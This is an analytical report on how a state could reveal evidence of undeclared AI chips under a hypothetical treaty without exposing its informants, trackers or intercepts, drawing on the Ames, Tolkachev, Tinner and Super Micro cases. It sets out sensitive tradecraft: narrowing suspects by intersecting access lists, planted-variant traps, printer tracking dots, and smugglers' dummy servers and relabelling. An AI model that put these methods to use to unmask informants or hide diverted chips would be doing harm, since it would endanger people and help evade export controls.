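# Disclosing intelligence on undeclared AI chips without exposing its sources

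## Undeclared AI chips and what it means to burn a source

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Developers use large fleets of them for research, training and serving finished models to customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Analysts often measure this power in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. A company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

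Undeclared AI chips are chips that a state holds but has left out of its declaration, which is its own statement of how many it has and where they are. A rival may learn of them from an informant, a hidden tracking device or an intercepted message. To prove that the chips exist, the rival usually has to show how it knows, and it can lose the informant or the technique by doing so. Intelligence services know this problem well from nuclear and chemical weapons.

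### Why states might declare chips, and why none has to

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic case for declarations. Rival states may share an interest in limiting the most dangerous uses of AI, but a state that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so each will want to check on the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also argues that an agreement may be politically possible only if the parties can check it. Chips are convenient to count, whereas electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up almost no space.

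This sort of openness has precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons report the amount and location of all their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Nothing similar exists for AI chips. Researchers have drafted several agreements, but no treaty publicly known to be in force in December 2026 obliges a state to declare its chips. The United States and China have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should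 involve humans, Bessent says*). They still disagreed over chip exports (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and Trump used the same gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

The nearest thing to a multilateral text is probably the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, in which ten countries promised to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Its stated aim is to combat unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, and it does not deal with declaring chips. China is not among the signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).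 The text provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

The existing rules are export controls, which are national law. The United States requires a licence to sell advanced chips to certain buyers. AsiaOne reported that the best chip Chinese customers could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, partly to cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Today's evidence about missing chips comes from the enforcement of such rules and mostly concerns diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country other than the one stated to the seller or the licensing authority. A smuggler who diverts chips breaks American law, but the government of the country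 where they end up never made a commitment about them. The chip cases of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence of how investigators find hardware and what they reveal in doing so, but much weaker evidence of what happens when one state accuses another of a false declaration. The evidence on that comes from nuclear, chemical and missile disputes.

### Correct is easier to check than complete

A declaration may be incorrect, if the chips it lists are not where the state says they are, or incomplete, if the state has left some out. Checking correctness is laborious but straightforward. Inspectors visit the listed data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move them afterwards. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could adopt this procedure immediately, given access. Checking completeness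 means showing that there are no other chips anywhere in the country, including in the back rows of a data centre inspectors have already visited.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations, at first concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Governments then strengthened inspections, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. But to find undeclared sites, the agency relies on tips that national intelligence services choose to give it. It also has an advantage that chip inspectors would lack, since uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation.

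*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses public figures to examine how much outsiders could find without tips. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings that house 15% of the total, but it was only looking for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Of the roughly 4.5 million chips not traced to a specific owner, 1.12 million were attributed to China in aggregate and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

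Satellites can help find data centres above a certain size. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plant, which looks odd on a small building. A thousand need only the kind of chiller found on hospital or supermarket roofs, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is hiding them, observers cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

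### Who could notice a missing chip

These limits are one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Few companies are involved in the early stages of that chain. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it, along with almost all other advanced logic chips. Three companies produce the fast memory that goes with it. Staff at these companies know well how many chips exist but have little idea where any given chip ends up.

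Further down the supply chain, people know less about totals and more about particular boxes. A server maker mounts the chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and records which serial numbers went into which. It ships the servers directly to a large customer or to a distributor, who resells them. The distributor is probably the best place to arrange a diversion, since it can send a crate to an address that doesn't match the name on the order. Its staff are also well placed to notice one. A sales manager knows who really placed the order, a warehouse clerk may see a label changed, and someone in accounts sees who paid. After that, a freight company and at least one customs service handle the shipment and its papers.

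The chain may end at two data centres, one named in the paperwork and one where the chips are installed. Technicians at the first can see that the racks are empty, or that the servers arrived and left a week later. At the second, the installers know what they are installing, and the landlord and the power company know at least that the new tenant uses a lot of electricity. Servers also break down, and years after the sale the server maker or the chip designer may receive a request for spare parts with a serial number that reveals the server is in the wrong country.

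### Burning a source

Most writing on AI verification stops at detection, which is about where an official's trouble begins. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly treat the discovery of a violation as the endpoint of their analysis. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, and note among its drawbacks that third parties will find it harder to verify.

To burn a source is to use intelligence in a way that lets the other side find the source and shut it off. A source is the person, device or intercepted channel that supplied the information. Publication is the most obvious way to burn one, but seizing a shipment or sending inspectors directly to the right site can reveal just as much. A method is a reusable collection technique, such as hiding trackers in shipments. Losing a method can do more damage than losing a source, because it can end many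 streams of information instead of one, including some that have nothing to do with chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five kinds of evidence that a state can gather without the suspect's cooperation: insiders, customs data, payments, imagery and energy use. Intercepted messages and trackers belong beside them. Wasil and colleagues ask what each kind can detect and how a cheat might evade it. What each would cost to reveal is a separate matter, and the answers differ a good deal:

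- Informants: exposure loses one source. Everybody knows that states recruit insiders, so the method survives, though the next recruit may be harder to persuade. The loss is still the gravest on the list, because the source is a person who may go to prison or worse.
- Intercepted messages: this depends on how the agency got them. If it had access to one phone, it loses one phone. If it can read an entire messaging service, a single verbatim quotation may be enough to make the other side abandon that service, and then the method is gone.
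- Trackers: mainly a method. The device itself is cheap, but smugglers who know about it will open and search every crate from then on. Press reports in 2025 attributed the technique to US authorities, so part of this loss has already happened.
- Customs records: usually neither, if they are the state's own. The other side already knows that customs services keep files. It may learn which discrepancy gave it away, and avoid that one next time. Records that a friendly official abroad passed on in secret are really an informant's evidence.
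- Payment records: much the same. Banks report suspicious transfers as a matter of routine, and buyers already use shell companies to get round them. Exposure may cost the view into one bank or one set of accounts.
- Satellite imagery: nothing, if a commercial satellite took the picture, and the best of those resolve objects smaller than a metre. An image from a secret satellite shows the rival how well that satellite sees, which is a loss of method.
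- Power data: if the readings come from espionage inside the grid operator, one leak closes off the source for every building on that grid. Readings from a sensor near the site lose only the sensor, at least until the other side starts looking for more.

The evidence that is safest to reveal also tends to prove the least. A flat 10-megawatt load is consistent with an AI data centre, but also with a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in their own country. A state could publish such readings from an open source without losing anything, but it would convince hardly anyone. Evidence from someone who handled the order, or from a tracker that travelled in the crate, is far more persuasive, but the state loses far more by revealing it. Customs papers with serial numbers would be an exception, though a state would be lucky to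 have them.

### State A and State B

In a hypothetical case, States A and B have signed a treaty that requires each to declare all its AI chips. State B declares 1,000,000, but State A has evidence of 40,000 more in a leased building missing from the declaration. The evidence comes from a sales manager at a distributor with 400 staff, trackers hidden in two of the shipments, and intercepted messages.

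Forty thousand chips would add only 4% to State B's declared total, but they are still well above what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, which begins at thousands of chips. If each is about as powerful as an H100, they could support one or two training runs of GPT-4's size at a time (scaled proportionally from Epoch AI's figure). They would fill about 5,000 servers, draw around 40 megawatts and need perhaps 8,000 square metres of floor space.

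That is large enough for a satellite to pick out if State B is careless, but State B could disguise the site by leasing much more space than the chips need. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a large building with one would look fairly ordinary from above. State B could later split the chips among eight buildings, with 5,000 in each, and link the buildings for training. Each building would then be below the 10-megawatt line. Pointing to global production figures would not help State A either, because the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company are more than 100 times as many as these 40,000.

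State A depends on three secret sources, each of which supplies something the others cannot. Only the sales manager, who saw the orders, can give the total number of chips. The trackers show that two shipments reached the address, but State A cannot use them to count the chips in those shipments or to learn anything about shipments without trackers. The messages are State A's only evidence that officials in State B knew about the purchase, and without them State B can claim that a company acted on its own. If State A announces the number, the address and the official involvement together, it makes its strongest accusation but puts all three sources at risk.

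## How released evidence can identify an informant in the chip trade

Suppose State A announces that State B is hiding 40,000 chips, and releases the building's address and some of the serial numbers as evidence. State B's counterintelligence service will want to know how State A found out. Its officers would probably start at the distributor, since the officials who arranged the purchase know which company supplied the chips. The officers can then rule out most of the distributor's 400 staff without interviewing anybody.

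### From three facts to one name

For each fact in the announcement, the officers list the people who had access to it, then keep only the names that appear on every list. These people form the anonymity set, since any one of them could have supplied the information. For example, 60 of the 400 staff might have known about the shipment, 25 might have seen the serial numbers and 15 might have known the delivery address.

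If State A reveals only the shipment, the sales manager is one of 60 candidates. Revealing the serial numbers as well makes this much worse. If seeing them had nothing to do with knowing about the shipment, the expected number of people who did both would be

400 × (60/400) × (25/400) = 3.75,

or about four. Adding the address multiplies this by 15/400, which brings it down to 0.14. Chance alone would then put somebody on all three lists only about one time in eight. The sales manager is on all three, so the officers end up with one name, and it is probably the right one.

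A released fact does more damage when fewer people know it. A fact that half the staff know just halves the number of possible informants, but one that 15 people know divides it by almost 27. State A can therefore release facts that are widely known within the distributor fairly safely, even in some detail.

At a real company, though, access to one detail isn't independent of access to another. Hardly anybody sees a list of serial numbers without knowing that there is a shipment, so the 25 people who saw the list are probably all among the 60 who knew about the shipment, and so are the 15 who knew the address. If those two groups overlap only by chance within the 60, we would expect about six people to be in both (25 × 15/60). If everyone who knew the address also saw the serial numbers, all 15 remain possible sources.

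| Facts released | Access independent | Both smaller groups within the 60 | Each group within the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shipment and serial numbers | 3.75 | 25 | 25 |
| Shipment, serial numbers and address | 0.14 | 6.25 | 15 |

Overlap usually protects the informant, but the division of work inside a company can expose them. If warehouse staff handle serial numbers and sales staff handle addresses, a sales manager who knows both stands out. State A will seldom have the distributor's access records, so it can't tell which column of the table applies. The informant may have a good idea, so "Who else knows this?" is probably the most useful question State A can ask them before it publishes anything.

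The officers' lists will also contain mistakes, because people overhear things or borrow a colleague's login. If each list omits one in ten of the people who had access, the true source appears on all three only 73% of the time (0.9 cubed). A careful investigator would therefore look at anyone on at least two lists, which would include the source 97% of the time. If access is independent, this would also bring in about seven people by chance, which is still few enough to put under surveillance.

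### How a real hunt went

The best public account of this method is the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 report on Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling the identities of the agency's Soviet informants to the Soviet Union in 1985. It describes how investigators started with the informants they had lost and looked for colleagues who had known about them. By mid-1988 they had counted 16 compromised informants. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had defected, certainly knew about three of them and might have known about seven more. He could not have known about the other six, so he could not have been responsible for all the losses.

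In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team identified 198 employees with access to the compromised cases and picked out 29 for priority attention. Its members admitted that this was more art than science. Some judged by who had access, others by which colleagues gave them "just some kind of vibes". Ames was on everybody's list, but several officials suspected other people more. The breakthrough came in 1992, when the team obtained his bank statements and found that many of his deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after he started spying.

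This gives State A only limited reassurance that a short list will not lead quickly to a name. The American team needed evidence for a prosecution, and for years it had only one investigator on the case, who was often busy with other leads. An authoritarian state could search the phones of all 15 candidates on the first day.

The other 14 people are also at risk, because they could be wrongly suspected. According to the Senate report, investigators spent a year looking into one of Ames's colleagues, who was living beyond a CIA salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the agency still took the colleague off sensitive work. A warehouse clerk wrongly suspected in State B could be treated much more harshly.

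State A may not find out that it has lost its source. To hide its success, the KGB, the Soviet security service, had one informant who was already under arrest contact somebody in the United States as if nothing had happened. It also passed stories to the CIA that blamed the losses on carelessness by CIA officers. If the sales manager keeps sending reports after the announcement, that is only weak evidence that the manager is safe.

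### Wording, dates and planted variants

Once the list is short, the officers can compare the announcement with the distributor's own documents. If it repeats a phrase that occurs in only one memo, they can identify the memo the informant saw. A copied spelling mistake is even stronger evidence. They can also use corrections. Suppose the order file listed 5,100 servers, each with eight chips, until somebody corrected the number to 5,000 on 14 June. If State A announces 40,800 chips, the officers can infer that its informant saw the file before that date and missed the correction. They can then rule out anybody who first opened the file later.

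An informant's own research leaves traces too. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet military research institute, had to sign out documents from outside his own field to answer the CIA's questions. According to Barry Royden's history of the case for the CIA, Tolkachev warned the agency in 1980 that his sign-out card would make him the leading suspect if the KGB looked into a leak. CIA technicians forged a less incriminating card, which he swapped for the real one in March 1981.

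In April 1983 the institute's security staff urgently requested the names of everyone with access to information on a fighter aircraft's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had given the CIA material on that system in March, but CIA headquarters noted that it had not shared the material outside the agency until June, so something else probably prompted the request. Tolkachev burned what he could of his spying equipment, and for several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. The list did not expose him, and he remained in place until 1985. Royden has little doubt that Howard betrayed him. A chip distributor's computer system would keep a more complete record of access than a library card, and a sales manager would find that record harder to replace.

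Counterintelligence officers can also use a planted-variant test to identify the source of the next leak. They give each suspect a slightly different version of the same text and see which version comes out. This takes little editing. If a memo has four places where either of two phrases would do, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible versions, enough for all 15 people on the short list. Nine such places would give 512 versions, enough for the entire staff. Even a leak that reproduces only two of the four places narrows the 15 suspects to about four.

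State A can defeat a test based on wording by paraphrasing, but a test that gives each suspect different facts is harder to defeat. If State B tells each suspect a different delivery date for the next shipment, paraphrasing won't remove the false date, and State B can embarrass State A by proving that nothing arrived that day. This kind of test can work even if State A publishes nothing, because State B's officers can name a different warehouse to each suspect and watch which one inspectors visit.

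This kind of trap mostly threatens a second release, because the officers must already suspect a leak before they set it. Suspects who talk to each other may notice that their versions differ, and staff who need the correct delivery date for their work will soon complain. State A can also wait for another source to confirm a detail before using it.

Publishing an image of a printed document can also expose the informant. Many colour laser printers cover each page with tiny yellow dots that encode the date, the time and the particular machine. An investigator with a good enough scan can use them to work out when and where somebody printed the page, whatever the text says.

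### Which chip data give most away

Little research has been published on which chip records expose informants, but the risk can be inferred from who handles the records. The most dangerous records to release are those that match a single file, because the distributor's system probably shows who opened it.

| Detail | How it narrows the search | What State A could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | A set of them may match one packing list exactly | A rounded number of chips |
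| Order number | It identifies one file | The year of the sale |
| Price | Discounts are often confidential even within a sales team | A range that covers several customers, or no price |
| Delivery date | Few people know it in advance, and it may change between versions | A later date by which the chips had certainly arrived |
| Exact total | Only somebody who saw every order could add it up | A range, such as 30,000 to 50,000 |

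The server maker, the customs service and a repair centre may all have the same serial numbers as the distributor. A single serial number could have come from any of them, so officers looking for the informant would have to search well beyond the distributor. A list of three hundred serial numbers in the same order as the distributor's packing list almost certainly came from the distributor, but it is also much better proof that the chips exist.

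Releasing evidence later conceals when the informant learned something and gives other people time to learn it. If 80 installers and contractors have visited the building by the time State A names it, the number of people who know the address rises from 15 to 95. This makes the sales manager harder to single out, although State B may have moved the chips by then.

State A could go further and announce only that State B bought 30,000 to 50,000 undeclared chips and keeps them in a certain city. If 50 of the 60 people who knew about the shipment also knew the city, about 50 candidates would remain. The officers would learn little from this, but other governments would not have much to check.

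### What exposure has cost

The two best-documented precedents are evidence of what may happen to informants after exposure, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely exposure is, because neither began with an announcement like State A's.

Swiss authorities suspected that the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco had helped Libya obtain components for a nuclear weapon from 2001 to 2003, as part of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. According to Swissinfo's *Papers on nuclear smuggling ring shredded*, the three men had reportedly also worked as undercover agents for US intelligence. An informant at a chip distributor might be in a similar position, since people who know how a smuggling network operates have often taken part in it.

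German authorities arrested Urs Tinner in 2004, and he was in Swiss custody from 2005. Spying for the CIA would have been a further offence under Swiss law. Swissinfo reported that Christoph Blocher, then justice minister, later told documentary makers he had discussed the case in Washington in 2007 and refused an American request for thousands of the files. In November 2007 the Swiss government had the files shredded. According to Swissinfo, the government said they included detailed plans for an atomic bomb, which Switzerland could not keep under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The press widely suspected that the real purpose was to hide the CIA's role.

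The government also dropped its inquiry into illegal acts on behalf of a foreign country. Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* presented this as apparent confirmation that the Tinners had helped the CIA. But the smuggling case continued, and on 30 May 2008, more than three years after Urs's arrest, a court refused bail to both sons. A parliamentary committee found the reasons for the shredding unconvincing and said the shredding had compromised the investigation (Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*).

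Copies of the files then turned up, and the government wanted those destroyed too. By July 2009 it was refusing to give the court key documents, and parliament objected that this violated the constitution, according to DW's *Swiss intrigue* (2009).

Officials eventually gave prosecutors access to the copies, with filler text replacing the most sensitive passages. Prosecutors brought charges in December 2011, and in September 2012 the Federal Criminal Court accepted a plea bargain. Once the judgments were final, the authorities destroyed nearly all the copies while IAEA representatives watched, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

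The case lasted about eight years in a friendly country with independent courts. If State A's distributor is in a third country, State A should expect prosecutors there to investigate the sales manager, and it may be unable to stop them without revealing its relationship with the manager.

The CIA's losses in China were far worse. Between late 2010 and the end of 2012 the Chinese authorities broke up most of its network there. The published counts all rest on anonymous officials, and they disagree:

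- A 2017 New York Times investigation put the number of sources killed at a dozen or more, and the number killed or imprisoned at 18 to 20. Three officials said that one man was shot in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building (The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants* carries the text).
- Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) gave a figure of around 30 executed, which includes people close to the informants. Its sources said that China eventually killed everyone it had detained, which is hard to square with the earlier account of prison terms.
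- Yahoo News reported more than two dozen deaths, a figure that Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022) repeats.

Officials also disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a traitor and suspected Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. Lee pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secrets to China and was sentenced to 19 years in prison in 2019, but the Justice Department acknowledged that it had no evidence he had handed any over, according to UPI (2019). Prosecutors said that Chinese intelligence had paid him more than $840,000, and his lawyers replied that nobody had proved where the money came from (South China Morning Post's *Ex-CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee gets 19 years in prison*). Former officials told Foreign Policy that Lee would not have known the informants' identities, so he could not have been responsible for all the losses. The same reasoning ruled out Howard as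 the only culprit in the 1980s.

Others blamed careless habits. Some FBI agents thought CIA officers in Beijing took the same routes to the same meeting places too often, and some officers met informants in a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones.

The third suspected cause was the internet system that the CIA used to communicate with its informants. New informants got a temporary version, which was supposed to be separate from the main one in case any of them turned out to be double agents. But a technical error let anyone who got into the temporary system reach the main one. Citizen Lab, which researches digital surveillance, later started from a single disguised CIA website and found a network of 885, partly because some had consecutive internet addresses registered to apparently fictitious companies. Consecutive serial numbers could similarly expose a batch of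 chips.

One former official told Foreign Policy that CIA and FBI investigators had concluded that a combination of causes destroyed the network. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. An announcement by State A that leaves 15 candidates may therefore be less safe than it looks, because State B's officers can combine it with a careless meeting or a suspicious website visit they already have on file.

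### Chinese law and the chip trade

China has since widened its counter-espionage law. The revision in force since July 2023 covers documents and data that bear on national security and interests, as well as state secrets. A delivery address or a packing list might not count as a state secret, but it could easily fall under the broader wording if the government regards the chips as strategically important. The law also lets state security officers inspect electronic devices and collect relevant records, and requires companies to cooperate. An investigator would need roughly these powers to draw up the access lists. Chinese criminal law allows the death penalty for the gravest espionage offences.

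Public cases against chip-sector staff for passing supply data abroad are hard to find, but a defence-industry case that China's Ministry of State Security published in June 2026 gives some idea of how the ministry treats people who come forward. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) reports that an employee revealed details of Chinese research projects while working as a paid consultant for a foreign company, then reported himself and escaped legal liability. The ministry has an obvious interest in publicising such a story. If fifteen people know they are on a short list, the story might lead one of them to confess or report a colleague.

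In November 2026 the New York Times reported that the same ministry had set up a working group to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, and to gather intelligence on the industry's supply chains. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises the report, which relies on serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. China has dismissed related espionage allegations as "pure fabrication". If the report is right, officers looking for an informant could find out from colleagues in their own ministry who handled the order, and might have a first list of names within hours of an announcement.

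## How disclosure exposes shipment tracking, surveillance and export enforcement

State A could leave the sales manager out of its announcement and rely on the two tracked shipments instead. That would be much safer for the manager, but it would also warn smugglers unconnected to State B about the tracking, so State A would find fewer hidden chips everywhere else.

### Why a method can cost more to lose than a source

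Suppose State A hides trackers in 20 suspicious shipments a year. It learns the final address of 60% of these shipments when smugglers don't search for trackers, but only 15% when they do. Exposure would cut the yield from 12 addresses a year to three. If the secret had a 20% chance of coming out each year anyway, State A could have expected about five more years at the higher yield (1/0.2), so it would lose about 45 addresses by announcing what it found (5 × 9).

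A sales manager who supplied three addresses a year over the same period would have provided 15. The number of addresses is a very poor measure of the loss if State B arrests the manager, but it helps explain why agencies guard their methods so closely.

The harm from disclosing a tracking or interception method depends largely on how easily its targets can adapt. Searching a crate for a tracker takes a few people and some time. Giving up phones is far harder for a network that has to arrange orders, freight and payments in several countries, so its members may keep using them even after they learn that somebody has been listening. Exposing an interception method may therefore do less harm than an agency fears if its targets have no good alternative.

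Governments that learn they are being watched have good alternatives, as Britain found out in 1927. It wanted to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union, but a police raid on Arcos, the Soviet trading company in London, had turned up little, so ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams out in Parliament. Moscow then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if the sender uses it properly, and British codebreakers lost most of their access to those messages for years.

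Releasing the evidence could weaken a technique that another agency uses to catch drug or weapons smugglers, so the officials who want to release it may not be the ones who bear the loss.

### The trackers in server shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China (republished in The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five more, who worked in the AI server supply chain, said they knew of trackers in shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

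Two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even in the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of chip resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro machines.

Reuters could not find out how often investigators had used trackers in chip cases or when they began. Its sources said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, is typically involved, and that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may be too. American investigators had tracked other controlled goods, including aircraft parts, for decades.

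The companies' replies did little to clarify which of them knew about the trackers. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Super Micro said it does not disclose its security practices and declined to comment on anything the authorities might be doing. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, which does not rule out someone else putting them in the packaging. AMD did not answer. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, thought the companies were about as likely to have known as not.

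For State A, the harm would go beyond corporate embarrassment. If a warehouse worker or freight agent put a tracker in a crate, revealing the tracker also gives State B's officers a short list of people who handled the crate, which leads them back to the source. The five supply-chain sources did not know who had installed the American devices or at what point on the route, so at least those details stayed secret.

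Some smugglers already knew about trackers before the Reuters report. Earlier in August 2025, US prosecutors had charged two Chinese nationals in California with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. According to an affidavit in that case, one alleged conspirator had told another to look carefully for a tracker on a batch of servers. The pictures of resellers removing the devices also predate the report.

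The report can only have changed the behaviour of smugglers who weren't searching yet. With the same invented figures as before, the loss shrinks quickly as their number falls:

| Share of smugglers already searching | Addresses a year before exposure | Addresses a year after exposure | Addresses lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 45 |
| One third | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 3 | 15 |
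| All | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Nobody outside the agencies knows which row is closest to the truth. If two thirds of the smugglers were already searching, the others would probably have heard about it within a year or two anyway, so even 15 would be too high. Those who had not heard were also more likely to be newcomers, whom investigators can often catch by other means. This suggests that the report did less damage than its headline implied.

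The disclosure probably still did some harm. A smuggler who had only half believed the rumour among resellers now had confirmation from people with direct knowledge, and so had a reason to search more thoroughly. A reseller who found a device might otherwise have blamed the manufacturer or a suspicious customer, but Reuters attributed the practice to the US government.

Disclosure may also have had benefits. A smuggler who fears trackers has to unpack every shipment, including those that contain none. Unpacking takes time and exposes the contents to more people, some of whom may talk. Reuters did not say why its two best-placed sources spoke to it, only that they wanted to stay anonymous because the subject was sensitive. They may have hoped to deter smugglers or may simply have been indiscreet.

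### China's questions about the H20

Two weeks earlier, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator asked Nvidia to hand over documents and explain alleged "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden functions that could let somebody locate the chip or shut it down remotely. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. A bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required exported chips to include location verification.

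The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had any such function, and Nvidia denied that it did. In a blog post on 5 August, Nvidia argued that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

It is hard to tell how much of this was about tracking. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese buyers had another reason to distrust the supply because the United States had blocked H20 sales in April before agreeing in July to let them resume. A security complaint would have been useful to Beijing even if officials there didn't believe it.

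A Chinese buyer has little reason to care whether the address was revealed by a device that police hid in a crate or by a function that the manufacturer built into a chip. When a state reveals covert trackers, it can therefore harm lawful sales and companies that had no part in placing the trackers. If State A announced that trackers had led it to the leased building, State B could demand that every foreign supplier prove its products contained no trackers. State B could also cite the trackers as a reason to refuse monitoring equipment that inspectors wanted to install openly.

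### What prosecutors showed in the $2.5 billion server case

A criminal charge is a more controlled kind of disclosure because prosecutors choose most of what goes into it. In March 2026, they charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, an employee of the company; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, though Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. Chang is a fugitive.

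Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm they call Company-1 spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, that would have bought 6,250 servers containing 50,000 chips, more than State B's hidden 40,000. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false paperwork named Company-1 as the user.

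The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real machines, to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. They later used some of the dummies for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection, and prosecutors say the two used a hair dryer to help move labels and serial-number stickers.

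Prosecutors revealed a good deal about what they had, but very little about how they got it:

| Evidence | What the announcement showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Two men preparing dummy servers in a rented warehouse | Who owned the cameras, and when investigators obtained the recordings |
| Encrypted messages | Their subjects, such as quantities, destinations in China and how to mislead compliance staff | Whether they came from a seized phone, a participant or an interception |
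| Dummy servers | Photographs, and an estimate that there were thousands | Whether the Commerce inspectors knew at the time that the servers were fake |
| Diverted shipments | At least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025 | How investigators followed them into China |

Because of these gaps, the next smuggler can't tell how investigators got the warehouse footage. The owner might have handed it over, police might have seized it, or somebody might have hidden a camera there. Each possibility calls for a different precaution, and taking all of them will make smuggling slower and more expensive. The source of the messages is similarly unclear. A reader might conclude that the US government can break an encrypted messaging application, when in fact somebody in the conversation had shown an investigator their phone. Prosecutors lose little by leaving such a mistake uncorrected.

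The disclosures also exposed one of the smugglers' methods. Inspectors and compliance staff around the world now know that correctly labelled servers may not contain a single working chip, and they can ask to see a few switched on. Publication therefore helped enforcement too, at least until smugglers find a better method. The same method would work against a declaration treaty, because a state could list 40,000 chips at a declared site, move them elsewhere and leave dummies for the inspectors to count.

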